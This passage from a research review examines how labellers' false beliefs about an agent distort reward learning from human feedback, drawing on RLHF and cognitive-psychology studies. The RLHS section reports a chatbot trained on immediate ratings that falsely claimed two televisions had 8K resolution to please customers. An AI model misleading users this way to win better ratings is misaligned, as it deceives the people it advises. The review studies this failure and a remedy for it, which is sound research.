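In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar and colleagues apply this idea to beliefs about what an agent can do. In their main example, also set near a cliff, a car can take a short road along the edge or a longer one inland. A labeller who expects the trained car to drive perfectly will prefer the short road, but if the car learns to follow that road imperfectly, it may go over the cliff.

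In this model of how labellers choose, they judge each action by its advantage, which is how much better it is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state. They work this out for the agent they imagine, which may be more or less capable than the real one. Under simplifying assumptions, including that labellers make no random errors, misjudging an action's value by δ lowers the trained agent's expected return by at most δ / (1 − γ). When γ is 0.99, this bound is 100 times δ.

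In their simulations, labellers with accurate beliefs usually produced better agents. But when the agent took random actions 10% of the time, labellers who thought it never did so produced a better agent (average return 3.11) than labellers who knew the truth (1.47).

They then tested whether such beliefs affect people's preferences. One group watched a video of a simulated car obeying the traffic laws and overtaking safely, a second group watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of recordings. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Of the 259 participants, 146 passed the attention and quality checks, and the researchers randomly removed eight of those to leave 46 in each group.

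People who had seen the crash leaned more towards the cautious drives than people who had seen the safe video (p = 0.015). The researchers describe the difference as small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen person who saw the crash will give more cautious answers than a randomly chosen person who saw the safe video about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only responses that people had given with extreme confidence.

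So what people think of an agent does seem to affect their preferences, at least when the contrast is strong. The study doesn't show that videos make beliefs more accurate. One video was flawless and the other ended in a crash, and nobody compared viewers' beliefs afterwards with how well the car really drove. For practical use, Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing a representative sample of the agent's current behaviour, and they warn that a selection which hides its failures would be manipulation.

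Even a fair sample may not correct beliefs about rare events. Someone who watches 100 trips by a robot that falls on 1 trip in 100 has a 37% chance of seeing no fall. A partial correction also leaves a large error. If the recordings lower the person's estimate from 0.2 to only 0.05, they will switch at 3 steps, and a system that assumes they now believe 0.01 will calculate a loss of 300.

After the videos, Dandekar and colleagues also asked people which skills the car should learn, and had GPT-4, a language model, rate the car's safety based on each reply. The ratings were lower in the group that saw the crash. This suggests that the video changed people's view of the car, but a crash might also make people care more about safety, which would shift their preferences in the same direction. A better check would be to ask, before and after the video, "Out of 100 drives like this, how many would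 end in a collision?" If people's preferences changed but their answers stayed the same, a change in that belief wouldn't explain the shift. If their answers changed too, we could check whether they had become more accurate.

### Waiting for the outcome

Sometimes the system being trained causes the false belief. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies chatbots that advise customers. Customers who rate the chatbot at the end of the conversation are rating how well they expect the purchase to turn out. Training on these ratings rewards the chatbot for making customers too hopeful. In one example, a chatbot trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

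The proposed remedy is to simulate what happens next and ask for the rating afterwards. This replaces a foresight value, which depends on what the customer believes after the conversation, with a hindsight value, which depends on a separate simulation of the outcome. The chatbot's claims don't affect the simulated television, so exaggeration no longer earns a better rating. This holds even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer.

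The same approach works at the cliff. Somebody who rates trips only after watching them end will, in 100 typical trips, give −60 to the one that ends in a fall and 0 to the other 99. The average is −0.6, which is the correct value of the edge for this person, whether they had expected one fall or twenty.

To test the method, Liang and colleagues had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots. One was trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirements.

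| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A product that failed the requirement scored −1 for usefulness, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on whether it was the cheapest suitable one. The first row shows that customers liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought. A system using only those early ratings would have had no basis for choosing the better adviser.

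This is strong evidence against relying on immediate ratings, though the test conditions were easy. The researchers assigned the requirements, so participants weren't shopping for things they wanted themselves. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, provided the training ratings in place of customers and simulated the outcomes.

The method depends on a simulation that can teach people the relevant facts. Such a simulation is simple enough to provide for a choice between three televisions, but Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of cause and effect will need something more elaborate. With a good simulation, prediction questions may add little to the estimate of what people want, but they can still catch errors that the simulation leaves uncorrected. In the shopping study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so anyone the chatbot had wrongly talked out of a suitable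 television would never have found out. Asking "If you bought this one, would it show 8K video?" would have revealed the mistake.

### A choice model with room for false beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy leave people's beliefs as they are and change the way the system interprets choices. They consider people who compare short recordings of an agent. Many systems assume that people score a recording by its partial return, which is the total reward for what it shows. Marklund and Van Roy propose the bootstrapped return instead:

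score = total reward shown in the recording + V(final state).

V is the person's estimate of everything that will follow, and it may be completely wrong. The system estimates V and the reward function together, as two sets of unknown numbers, rather than calculating V from the dynamics.

Suppose we show the person at the cliff two recordings, one of a robot falling and one of a robot taking a detour. Both continue until a robot is back at its base, though after the fall that robot is a replacement. The final states are the same, so V cancels and the person chooses based on what the recordings show. They will prefer the fall once the detour adds more than 60 steps, which gives us the loss directly. Their beliefs about the risk don't affect the choice, because both outcomes have already happened. Recordings or animations can provide this comparison when ordinary trips can't.

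Not every pair has to end in the same state. Marklund and Van Roy prove that if a reward function and a V together reproduce all of a person's preferences between recordings, then the reward function is correct. They make two assumptions:

- Some reward function captures what the person prefers among whole futures.
- The person judges a recording by imagining how things would go on from its final state. They always use the same rule for this, true or false, and it must be one in which the starting point makes no difference in the long run.

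The long-run condition fits irreversible harm poorly. It fits better when somebody will replace a lost robot than when the loss changes everything that follows.

Their tests used two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 25-square grid. One held the same false belief about the edges of the grid as the person in the treasure example. The method recovered the same reward from both, but needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the average error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger differences in V slowed it down, and showing only pairs with the same final state sped it up.

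These simulated people chose exactly as the model assumes. Real people may not, so Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what happens when people choose differently. One alternative is that people choose based on the cumulative advantage, judging how good each decision was given how they think the world works.

| What people actually score | System assumes partial return | System assumes cumulative advantage | System assumes bootstrapped return |
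|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Correct reward | Not reliable | Correct reward |
| Cumulative advantage, with true beliefs | Correct reward | Correct reward | Correct reward |
| Cumulative advantage, with false beliefs | Not reliable | Not reliable | Not reliable |
| Bootstrapped return | Not reliable | Not reliable | Correct reward |

The bootstrapped return is the safest assumption in the table, but it still fails when people use false beliefs to judge decisions. The system then makes the same mistake as in the treasure example, however much data it has. Dandekar and colleagues' model of choice is also based on advantages. If people choose that way, the guarantee no longer covers labellers who are wrong about the dynamics.

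Asking "Where will the robot be if it moves left from here?" would at least identify these labellers. It might also reduce the number of comparisons needed, since a few answers could replace some of the separate numbers in V, though the simulations didn't test this. Asking would also show whether people's beliefs change as they watch. The labellers in Marklund and Van Roy's model keep the same beliefs throughout, but a real person who sees the robot stop at the left-hand wall may realise that there is no way through. The researchers suggest extending the model to allow for this.

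### How exact a model of beliefs has to be

Anyone who wants to use people's beliefs, whether inferred from actions or from answers, has to decide how to describe them. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, think it is unrealistic to assume that people hold a probability for every possible sequence of events. They describe a belief as a list of features, with a number for how strongly the person thinks each is present. The person's feedback is then the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by how much the person likes that feature.

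One of their examples is a person who evaluates computer code for security holes, syntax errors, simplicity and whether it works. One piece of code has a security hole that the person doesn't notice, and the other pieces have none. The person therefore counts zero security holes every time, and their feedback would be the same whether they hated security holes or loved them. Even perfect knowledge of the person's beliefs doesn't reveal which. Adding a piece of code with a hole the person does notice solves this, because the difference between its score and the score of otherwise identical code shows how much they mind security holes, even though they are still wrong about the first one.

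Lang and Forré then drop the assumption that the system has an exact model of the person's beliefs, because researchers don't have a complete list of the features people care about. They prove that a looser model is enough under two conditions. The model must be able to represent every combination of preferences and feedback that the true model could produce, which they call covering the true model. The feedback must also leave only one possible answer about what the person values. They suggest building such models from large pretrained AI systems, but the paper is theoretical and they present this as a preliminary proposal.

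Meeting one of the two conditions makes the other harder to meet. In the cliff example, we could drop p and treat the person's unease about the edge as a separate feature. This model allows for any belief about the risk, but the 12 steps then measure only the unease and don't tell us the loss from a fall. To find that loss, we would have to show the person an actual fall, as in Marklund and Van Roy's approach, or ask how likely they think a fall is.

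Lang and Forré's result also makes the task easier for researchers who do ask. People's answers need to describe their minds only well enough to rule out the wrong preferences. For example, it would be useful to ask someone evaluating code, "Could an attacker break into this program?" If the person answers no for every program, including those with security holes, the researcher knows that the feedback contains no information about how much that person minds security holes. But the researcher has to think of asking about security.

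## Whether stated predictions match the beliefs behind choices

Dividing 12 steps by the stated risk gives the right loss only if the person at the cliff acts on the risk they report. The trips alone can't show whether they do, because whatever risk the person states, some loss will fit their choices.

Researchers can't see the belief behind a choice, but if they know what a person is trying to achieve, they can work out what the person expected each action to do and compare that with what the person says. If they don't know the goal, they can try to change people's beliefs and see whether their answers and feedback change together.

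### When researchers know the goal

In *Inferring learners' knowledge from observed actions* (Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths, 2012), 25 people learned to fly a spaceship by trying out buttons. Each button moved the ship a fixed distance, either in a random direction or usually in the same one. At six points, people also had to plan and enter a series of button presses to take the ship to a given target. They could use drop-down menus below the buttons to state what they thought each one did.

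The researchers inferred the same beliefs from the flight plans alone. For every possible set of button effects T, they calculated how probable the person's presses would be if the person believed T and was noisily rational. Bayes' rule then gives

P(T | presses) ∝ P(presses | T) × P(T).

In 73% of the flight plans (about 110 of 150), the most probable T matched the person's stated beliefs about the buttons they had used. Guessing would do much worse. For example, if each button could go in any of four directions or at random, a guess would be right one time in five for one button and one time in 25 for two.

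The other 27% may partly reflect ambiguous button presses rather than a gap between what people said and what they believed. Suppose the target is two squares up and two to the right, and someone presses A twice and B twice. They may think that A goes up and B goes right, or the reverse, and the presses fit both. Rafferty and colleagues found that when the presses were ambiguous, the model tended to give similar probabilities to all the explanations that fitted. The 73% counts only the most probable explanation, so some of the misses are probably cases where the model ranked the person's stated belief just below another explanation. The person's menu choices would show which explanation was right, which is a point in favour of asking.

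A longer article from the same project, *Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions* (2015), reports that in two lab experiments the model recovered people's beliefs about as accurately as human observers did. This suggests that many of the model's misses come from actions that carry too little information rather than from a bad model. The result doesn't rule out real disagreements between what people said and what they did, because an observer who sees only the actions would miss those too. Rafferty's doctoral thesis, *Applying Probabilistic Models for Knowledge Diagnosis and Educational Game Design*, adds that feedback based on the inferred beliefs helped people learn more efficiently, which suggests that the inferences at least partly matched what people thought.

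Rafferty and colleagues also applied the model to a game in which students play a microbe and buy cell parts to survive. They inferred from the moves of 127 students how many mitochondria and chloroplasts each student thought was best. These estimates predicted the students' scores on a later test of their understanding, though a test score is a much looser comparison than a menu.

These results are encouraging, but beliefs about what a button does are among the easiest to report. Pressing the button caused movement either up or left, and people had just seen which. The researchers also set the target of each flight, so the model did not have to infer what people wanted.

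### Players who act against their own predictions

Economists have made a similar comparison using games with known payoffs and found much less agreement. A player's stated belief about an opponent implies a best response, the action with the highest expected payoff under that belief. Suppose you say there is a 0.7 probability that your opponent will play Left. If Top pays you 10 against Left and nothing against Right, its expected payoff is 7. If Bottom pays 4 against Left and 9 against Right, its expected payoff is 5.5. Top is therefore your best response, and playing Bottom would be inconsistent with your stated belief.

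In Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (2008), people played 14 two-player games with three actions per player and stated what they expected their opponents to do. Players made the best response to their own stated beliefs only about half the time. Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, give the rate as 52%, or 59% when players stated their beliefs before they acted. Players choosing at random would make the best response 33% of the time. They would reach 52% if they deliberately made the best response 28% of the time and chose at random otherwise.

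Some of these failures could be ordinary mistakes, since noisily rational players sometimes choose Bottom and may also state their beliefs carelessly. In an earlier working paper, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2004) therefore fitted one statistical model, similar to the joint likelihood for the cliff, to the actions and stated beliefs together. Even after allowing for noise, they rejected the hypothesis that the actions and stated beliefs were consistent.

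The difference was also systematic, in that players seemed to think harder about the opponent's incentives when they stated beliefs than when they chose actions. A systematic difference is worse for reward learning than noise, which averages out over many answers. If people think carefully when asked about a robot but rate recordings on a quick impression, their answers may be consistently more accurate than the beliefs behind their ratings. Asking more questions of the same kind would not correct this, and would make researchers more confident in a wrong estimate of those beliefs.

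Other experiments have found better agreement between predictions and choices. Most of the rates in the studies that Wolff and Folli list fall between 56% and 75%. The rate was 89% in one study of games with two actions per player, but random play would produce 50% agreement in such games. Even flawed answers can improve on the assumption that everybody's beliefs are correct, as they did in Bellemare and colleagues' study of the ultimatum game.

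Wolff and Folli suggest that people often have no single belief to report. In their main experiment, 55 people faced 24 tasks, each with four labelled boxes. They won 7 euros if they picked a different box from a randomly selected participant in an earlier experiment, so the best response was the box they thought that participant was least likely to have picked. They picked that box about 68% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. Before each task they saw between 0 and 360 of the earlier participants' choices, but seeing more did not make their own choices more consistent with their stated beliefs.

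To explain this, Wolff and Folli use a model in which people have a spread of possible probabilities in mind and draw one each time they need a belief. Suppose the person at the cliff wavers between a risk of 0.1 and a risk of 0.3, a fall would lose them 60 steps, and the detour would add 10. If 0.1 comes to mind, the expected loss from a fall is 6 steps, so they take the edge. If 0.3 comes to mind, the expected loss is 18 steps, so they order the detour. If they order the detour and a moment later answer "10 in 100", they seem to contradict themselves, although the choice and the answer came from the same uncertain belief.

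A follow-up experiment tested this by asking people for their beliefs, waiting seven seconds and asking again. People often gave different answers although they had learned nothing new, and the model predicted when this would happen. The model also explains the result about information, because evidence that contradicts a person's first impression can leave them less sure. Showing someone recordings of a robot may therefore improve their beliefs without making their answers match their choices.

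People may also use different knowledge for different physical prediction tasks. Smith, Battaglia and Vul (2018), in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, asked 35 students, three of whom they later excluded, about a ball that flies off a pendulum when its cord breaks. On a computer, the students moved a bucket to catch the ball, or chose when to cut the cord so that the ball would drop into a fixed bucket. The screen hid the ball's flight. Afterwards they drew the ball's path on four paper diagrams. Their catches and releases were consistent with roughly correct physics plus some uncertainty, but their drawings varied from person to person and were often wrong. A second experiment let people watch the pendulum swing, which showed them the ball's speed but did not make the physics in their drawings more accurate. Placing a bucket where the ball will land is also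 a prediction, so the difference isn't simply between what people say and what they do. A researcher who wants to know why somebody chose one catch over another should probably ask them to place a bucket rather than draw the ball's path.

### When the goal is unknown as well

Gong and Zhang's method, which infers beliefs and preferences together from ratings, doesn't need a known goal, and they compared its results with what people said. It works in four steps:

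1. Guess how much the person cares about each feature of a situation, and what they think each of the robot's actions does.
2. Calculate how the person would then expect the robot to behave, as a probability for each action in each state.
3. Predict the person's rating of a recording from how closely the robot's actions match that expectation.
4. Adjust the guesses to make the person's real ratings more probable.

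The predicted rating in step 3 is the highest possible rating multiplied by the geometric mean of the probabilities the person gave to the robot's actions. One very unexpected action therefore greatly lowers the predicted rating. For example, if the person gave three actions probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.081, or about 0.43, and with a top rating of 5 the predicted rating is about 2.2.

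Ratings alone don't separate beliefs from preferences, so the method reaches a single result by using prior assumptions about which values are plausible. Comparing its results with people's own answers therefore also tests those assumptions.

The researchers ran that check with a robot that fetches coffee. When it rains, the robot can use an umbrella to stay dry, but it may then spill the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and another saw a mobile robot without a human shape. The researchers recruited 20 people for each group through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They dropped those who failed an attention check or finished in under three minutes, which left 12 in each group.

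Right after the instructions, before seeing the robot do anything, all participants rated two things on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated how much more likely the robot was to spill the coffee while using an umbrella, and how much they cared about the robot getting wet.

| Average answer (1 to 5) | Mobile robot | Humanoid robot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spilling more likely with an umbrella | 2.92 | 3.58 | 0.047 |
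| Caring about the robot getting wet | 2.83 | 3.67 | 0.027 |

People expected the humanoid to spill more, although Gong and Zhang had set it up to spill less. Each person then rated seven recordings, and Gong and Zhang estimated people's beliefs and preferences from those ratings. In these estimates, people generally thought the humanoid was more likely to spill and cared more about it getting wet. Both differences are in the same direction as people's answers. With a version of the method that assumed people knew the true chance of a spill, the estimates implied that they cared *less* about the humanoid getting wet.

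That error could arise from the same tradeoff between risk and loss as in the cliff example. Someone who expects the robot to spill their coffee if it uses an umbrella, but still wants it to use one in the rain, must strongly dislike the robot getting wet. A system that assumes this person knows spills are rare can explain the same ratings with only a mild dislike.

Still, this is weak evidence that stated beliefs match the beliefs behind ratings. With 12 people in each group, one or two different answers could have moved a p-value of 0.047 above the usual threshold of 0.05. More importantly, Gong and Zhang compare group averages and don't report whether the individuals who said that spills were likely were also the ones whose ratings implied it. Even if the method's estimates were unrelated to the answers, each of the two differences would have an even chance of pointing the right way, so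 both would do so about one time in four. The chance is probably higher than that, because when the method overestimates the risk of spilling, it also tends to overestimate the dislike of a wet robot.

### Changing the belief to see whether feedback follows

Shaheen and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 211 participants. People helped a character called Elfie plan routes to a cookie across maps full of holes. The researchers randomly assigned each person to maps that looked like dry grass or maps that looked like ice. Participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan, so they couldn't learn from the results. At the start, everyone rated from 1 to 5 how likely Elfie was to slip on a route beside the holes, and planned their own route.

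Participants then read new information, also assigned at random. Some read that the ground was stable and the edges completely safe, and others read that the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Everyone again rated the risk of slipping, and gave three kinds of feedback in random order. They chose between pairs of routes, corrected routes by dragging points along them, and placed obstacles that made Elfie stop and replan.

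The researchers scored all three by whether the resulting routes looked more like good routes for slippery ground or for stable ground. They assumed that on slippery ground each step beside a hole carried a one-in-three chance of slipping towards it, and that falling in was as bad as taking 100 ordinary steps. One step along an edge is therefore as bad, on average, as about 33 ordinary steps, so a long detour is often worthwhile.

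To find out how much of the instructions' effect went through the rating, they used mediation analysis, which fits two equations:

rating = a × instruction + baseline measures + error

feedback = c′ × instruction + b × rating + baseline measures + error

Here a is how far the instructions moved the rating, and b is how much the feedback differed between people who read the same instructions but gave different ratings. The product a × b is the indirect effect, the part of the instructions' influence that seems to act through the belief about slipping. The direct effect, c′, is the remaining influence. In the table, a positive number means the warning about slippery ground pushed people towards higher ratings or more cautious routes. All effects are in standard deviations.

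| | Maps with dry grass | Maps with ice |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions on rating (a) | 1.326 | 0.918 |
| Rating on feedback (b) | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect (a × b), with 95% interval | 0.593 (0.292 to 0.920) | 0.327 (0.149 to 0.547) |
| Direct effect (c′) | 0.475 (p = 0.021) | 0.662 (p < 0.001) |

Both intervals exclude zero, so people's stated beliefs predicted their feedback. This link did not differ significantly between comparisons, corrections and obstacles, and Shaheen and colleagues conclude that switching to another type of feedback won't remove the influence of false beliefs. The indirect effect looks smaller on ice, but not significantly so.

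The direct effects matter just as much for anyone who wants to correct feedback using stated beliefs. The rating accounts for about 56% of the instructions' total influence on the dry-grass maps and only about 33% on the icy ones. Suppose a warning about ice raises the risk that someone at the cliff acts on from 0.05 to 0.2, while their real loss from a fall stays at 60 steps. They used to switch at 3 steps and now switch at 12. If their answers capture only a third of the change in risk, they say 5 in 100 before the warning and 10 in 100 after it. The system then calculates a loss of 3 / 0.05 = 60 steps before the warning and 12 / 0.1 = 120 after it, wrongly doubling its estimate of how much the person minds a fall.

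### How far the causal reading holds

The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so we can be fairly sure that the instructions changed both the ratings and the feedback. Dandekar and colleagues had already shifted people's preferences with a crash video, but did not measure a prediction in between.

The step from the rating to the feedback is less certain, because the researchers could not assign the ratings at random. People who read the same warning but rate the risk differently may also differ in other ways. A nervous person might circle 5 and choose long routes because they hate the thought of Elfie falling, even if they think a fall is no more likely than others do. The baseline measures, which include an earlier rating and an earlier route, account for some of these differences, but not for those that appear only after people read the warning. For example, someone eager to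 please might give a high rating and choose cautious routes because both seem to be what the researchers want.

People rated the risk before the feedback, so they can't have chosen the rating to justify the routes they had picked. But after saying that Elfie is very likely to slip, a person may feel that they ought to keep her away from the edge, and this would make beliefs and feedback look more closely related than they normally are. It is somewhat reassuring that Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found mostly insignificant effects of asking for beliefs on later actions. Shaheen and colleagues could have checked for this effect directly by including a group that never rated the risk.

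The wording of the instructions probably explains some of the direct effect. The researchers tried to describe the ground without telling people what to do, but the safe version began with "Relax" and the dangerous one with "BE CAREFUL!" People may simply have followed this advice. The instructions could also have changed beliefs that the rating did not cover. Each person rated only one route beside the holes, and might have had different expectations about other parts of the map.

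Noise in the rating could also explain some of the direct effect. People with the same belief may circle different numbers, and five options may be too few to show every difference in belief. This noise makes b too small, so some of the belief's influence is counted as a direct effect of the instructions. If the instructions worked entirely through the belief about slipping, b would have to be about 0.81 on the dry-grass maps and 1.08 on the icy ones. Noise would therefore have to lower b by 44% from its true value on the dry-grass maps and by 67% on the icy ones. A single rating might be noisy enough to cause the first reduction, but the second seems less likely.

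The study gives good evidence that beliefs about how the world works influence feedback, and that answers to a simple question reflect part of that influence. It doesn't show that those answers are the right numbers to use in a calculation. A rating of 4 out of 5 isn't a probability, and two people who both think Elfie will slip one time in three may rate that differently, one as a 3 and the other as a 4. The researchers also made the instructions as different as they could, while real misunderstandings of a robot may be much subtler.

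### An experiment that would settle the matter

To find out whether people report the beliefs they act on, we need to measure a person's stated belief and the belief behind their choices on the same scale, in a task where we don't know what the person wants. The cliff task can do this if we add a second route where a wheel with marked sections decides whether the robot falls, so that people can see the odds.

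1. Show each person recordings of 100 trips along the edge of the cliff, and vary the number of falls at random between, say, 2, 10 and 30.
2. Offer detours of different lengths around the cliff, and find the length at which the person switches.
3. Offer detours around the route with the wheel, and change the odds on the wheel until the person switches at the same length as before.
4. Ask how many of the next 100 trips along the cliff would end in a fall. A random third of the participants answer this before step 2, another third answer it after step 3, and the rest never see the question.

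Someone who switches at 12 steps beside the cliff, and also at 12 steps when the wheel gives a 20% chance of a fall, is treating the cliff as a 20% risk. We don't need to know how bad a fall is for them, because it is equally bad on both routes. We also don't need to assume that they multiply probabilities by losses correctly, as long as they make the same mistakes both times. Their answer in step 4 should then be about 20.

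The design assumes that people treat a 20% chance they can see the same way as one they have guessed. Some people are warier of unknown odds, and they would match the cliff to a wheel with more than a 20% chance of a fall even if their honest estimate was 20%. To measure this effect, the researchers could tell another group the exact risk at the cliff and have them go through the same steps. If these people also match the cliff to a wheel with higher odds than they were told, the gap can't come from a difference between two beliefs.

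Randomly varying the number of falls people see solves the problem of noisy ratings. Suppose people who saw 30 falls answer 20 points higher on average than people who saw 10, but match the cliff to a wheel with odds only 5 points higher. Individual carelessness can't explain that difference, because it would average out within each group. The recordings would have changed people's stated predictions much more than the beliefs they acted on. Comparing their choices with those of people who never answered the question would show whether asking it affects the choices.

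If answers and wheels agreed, a researcher could divide 12 by the stated risk with some confidence. A consistent gap could be corrected. If everyone reported half the risk they acted on, for example, the researcher could double the answers before dividing. But the ratio might vary widely from person to person. If one person reported half the risk they acted on and another reported twice as much, dividing by their answers would give losses of 120 and 30 steps, even if both minded a fall as much as 60 steps.

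## Asking where a ball, vehicle, cursor or robot will go

The person at the cliff could state the risk of a fall as a single number. Many of the beliefs behind people's choices are about movement, such as how far a robot will swing out on a turn. People can express these beliefs by drawing the path, choosing it from a set, clicking on a point, putting a hand or a paddle in the way, or saying what will happen after a recording stops. The format matters because people can draw a ball following one path and then reject an animation of the same path as unnatural.

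### Drawing the path

In a well-known task, people draw the path a ball takes after it shoots out of a curved tube lying flat on a table. The correct answer is a straight line, because nothing pushes the ball sideways once it has left the tube. McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980), in *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*, gave problems of this kind to 47 students, about two-thirds of whom had taken a physics course. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics*, a news report from the same year, 33% of the students drew a curved path when the tube was shaped like a C, 51% when it was a spiral, and 30% when the ball was instead whirled on a string and let go.

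In interviews, some of the students said that the tube gives the ball a curving momentum, which gradually wears off. Someone who believes this will draw a path that bends at first and then straightens, and a researcher can measure how soon it straightens. Asking "Will the ball go straight?" wouldn't show the bend or how soon it ends. A drawing doesn't show speed, though, so a researcher who needs to know when people expect the ball to arrive has to ask them to mark where it will be after each second.

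Drawing also suits people who struggle to put their expectations into words. In *Development of intuitive theories of motion* (Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt, 1986), children as young as four drew the ball's path. Preschoolers and kindergartners did as well as college students, while school-aged children made more mistakes.

The path people draw for something leaving a curved tube depends a great deal on what that thing is. Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander (1986), in *Intuitive reasoning about abstract and familiar physics problems*, set a clear plastic spiral tube on a table in front of 80 students, who drew the paths a ball and a stream of water would take out of it. Only 31 drew a straight path for the ball, but 53 did for the water. Both paths were straight in 25 students' drawings and neither was in 21. Another 28 students drew only the water's path straight and 6 drew only the ball's,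 so 34 of the 80 drew a straight path for one but not the other.

Correctly predicting the water's path first did not significantly help students predict the ball's. In a follow-up, one student with two years of high-school physics and top grades said that water comes straight out of a garden hose even when the hose is twisted, but that a ball would keep following the curve of the tube. Kaiser and her co-authors suggest that people first look for a memory of something similar, and reason from general principles only if they don't find one.

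If that is right, a researcher can't assume that an answer about a dot on a diagram holds for a vacuum cleaner. It also limits how well a few parameters can describe a person's internal dynamics model. A single number for "how much things curve after leaving a tube" would be wrong for those 34 students, who would need one number for balls and another for water.

Researchers have also scored these drawings by different rules. Kaiser and her co-authors counted a path as straight if it bent by no more than 10 degrees and left the tube in the right direction. Jennings and Davies (2017), in *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief*, counted any curved line as an error, and 62.5% of the 24 students who drew the spiral problem made one. A reward learning system that infers what somebody expected can use the curve they drew, right or wrong, without scoring it this way.

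### Why one click is not enough

Clicking on a point is quicker than drawing, and the answer is easier to measure. But a single click leaves the shape of the path open. Suppose a wheeled robot has orders to drive straight ahead, and a person expects it to drift to the left. Let x be the distance ahead in metres, and suppose the drift they expect, also in metres, is

drift = a·x + c·x².

If people think the wheels point slightly to the left, they expect the robot to move in a straight line at a slant, and c is 0. If they think the left wheel turns more slowly than the right one, they expect the robot to veer off more and more, and a is 0.

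We ask the person to click where the robot will be when it is 1 metre ahead, and they click 0.2 metres to the left, so a + c = 0.2. The click fits a slant with a = 0.2, a curve with c = 0.2, or any mixture of the two that adds up to 0.2. Asking the same question a hundred times would measure the sum more precisely but would not separate a from c, just as more trips past the cliff could not separate the risk from the loss.

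A click at 2 metres does separate them. The expected drift there is 2a + 4c, which is 0.4 for the slant and 0.8 for the curve. If we call the two answers d₁ and d₂, then

c = (d₂ − 2d₁) / 2 and a = 2d₁ − d₂ / 2.

Someone who clicks at 0.6 expects a bit of both, with a and c each equal to 0.1.

The difference affects what we conclude about the person's preferences. Suppose a vase is 2 metres ahead and 0.8 metres to the left, and the person stops the robot before it gets that far. If they expected the curve, they stopped it to prevent a collision. If they expected the slant, they thought the robot would miss the vase by 40 centimetres, so the stop suggests that they want a wider margin than that. With only the click at 1 metre, we couldn't tell whether they wanted that wider margin.

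Where we put the extra click also matters. At 1.2 metres, the slant predicts a drift of 0.24 metres and the curve predicts 0.288 metres. An unsteady click could easily hide this difference of less than 5 centimetres. At 2 metres, the predictions are 40 centimetres apart. The gap keeps growing further out, but people may also be less sure of their answers there.

A third click tests whether the formula describes the person's belief. If it does, someone who clicks at 0.2 and then 0.8 should click at 1.8 when the robot is 3 metres ahead. If they instead think the turn wears off, like the students who believed in curving momentum, they might expect the robot to run straight from 2 metres onwards and click at 1.6. No values of a and c fit 0.2, 0.8 and 1.6.

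A drawn path covers the same positions as these clicks, but its points depend on one another. If somebody starts the line at too steep an angle, the error carries through to every later point. Having people make each click on a separate copy of the picture avoids this.

When a moving object disappears, people tend to remember it as slightly further along than it was, an effect psychologists call representational momentum. In experiments with rotating shapes, people often accept a position 2 to 4 degrees too far as the one where the shape stopped, and the error grows with speed. If the robot vanishes before the person clicks, this error may account for part of the distance they indicate. Leaving the robot's last position on the screen avoids the problem.

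### Choosing a path, still or moving

People can pick the path that looks right instead of producing one. In *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985) used this method with the curved tube, showing the possible paths either as still pictures or as moving displays. Adults chose the straight path more often when they saw the ball move, though some women still chose a curved one. Telling people to imagine the motion did not improve their choices among the still pictures.

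*Observer Properties for Understanding Dynamical Displays* (Proffitt and Kaiser, 1991) describes a similar result with a pendulum whose string breaks at the top of its swing. The weight is not moving at that moment, so it falls straight down. Many people asked to draw its path on paper show it flying off along a curve. When they watch animations, though, they see the swing end before the fall begins, and they judge animations of their own mistaken predictions to be unnatural.

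A researcher studying preferences wants the answer that matches the belief behind a person's choice, even if that answer is wrong. Suppose someone approves a robot's route on a map because they think its cargo would fall straight down if dropped. Asking them to draw the cargo's path is probably a better way to measure that belief than asking them to choose among animations, because they also approved the route from a still picture. If they rated a video of the robot, asking them to choose among animations is probably better. Watching the animations may also correct a false belief, so the researcher should collect the person's feedback on the robot before showing them.

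Animation does not always help. Jennings and Davies report that McCloskey and Kohl (1983) found no significant difference between still and moving versions of a similar problem. In *Understanding Projectile Acceleration*, Hecht and Bertamini (2000) found that up to half of the people they tested on paper believed a thrown ball keeps speeding up after it leaves the hand. People made the same mistake with animations of balls thrown at shallow angles, and they accepted some very odd flight paths.

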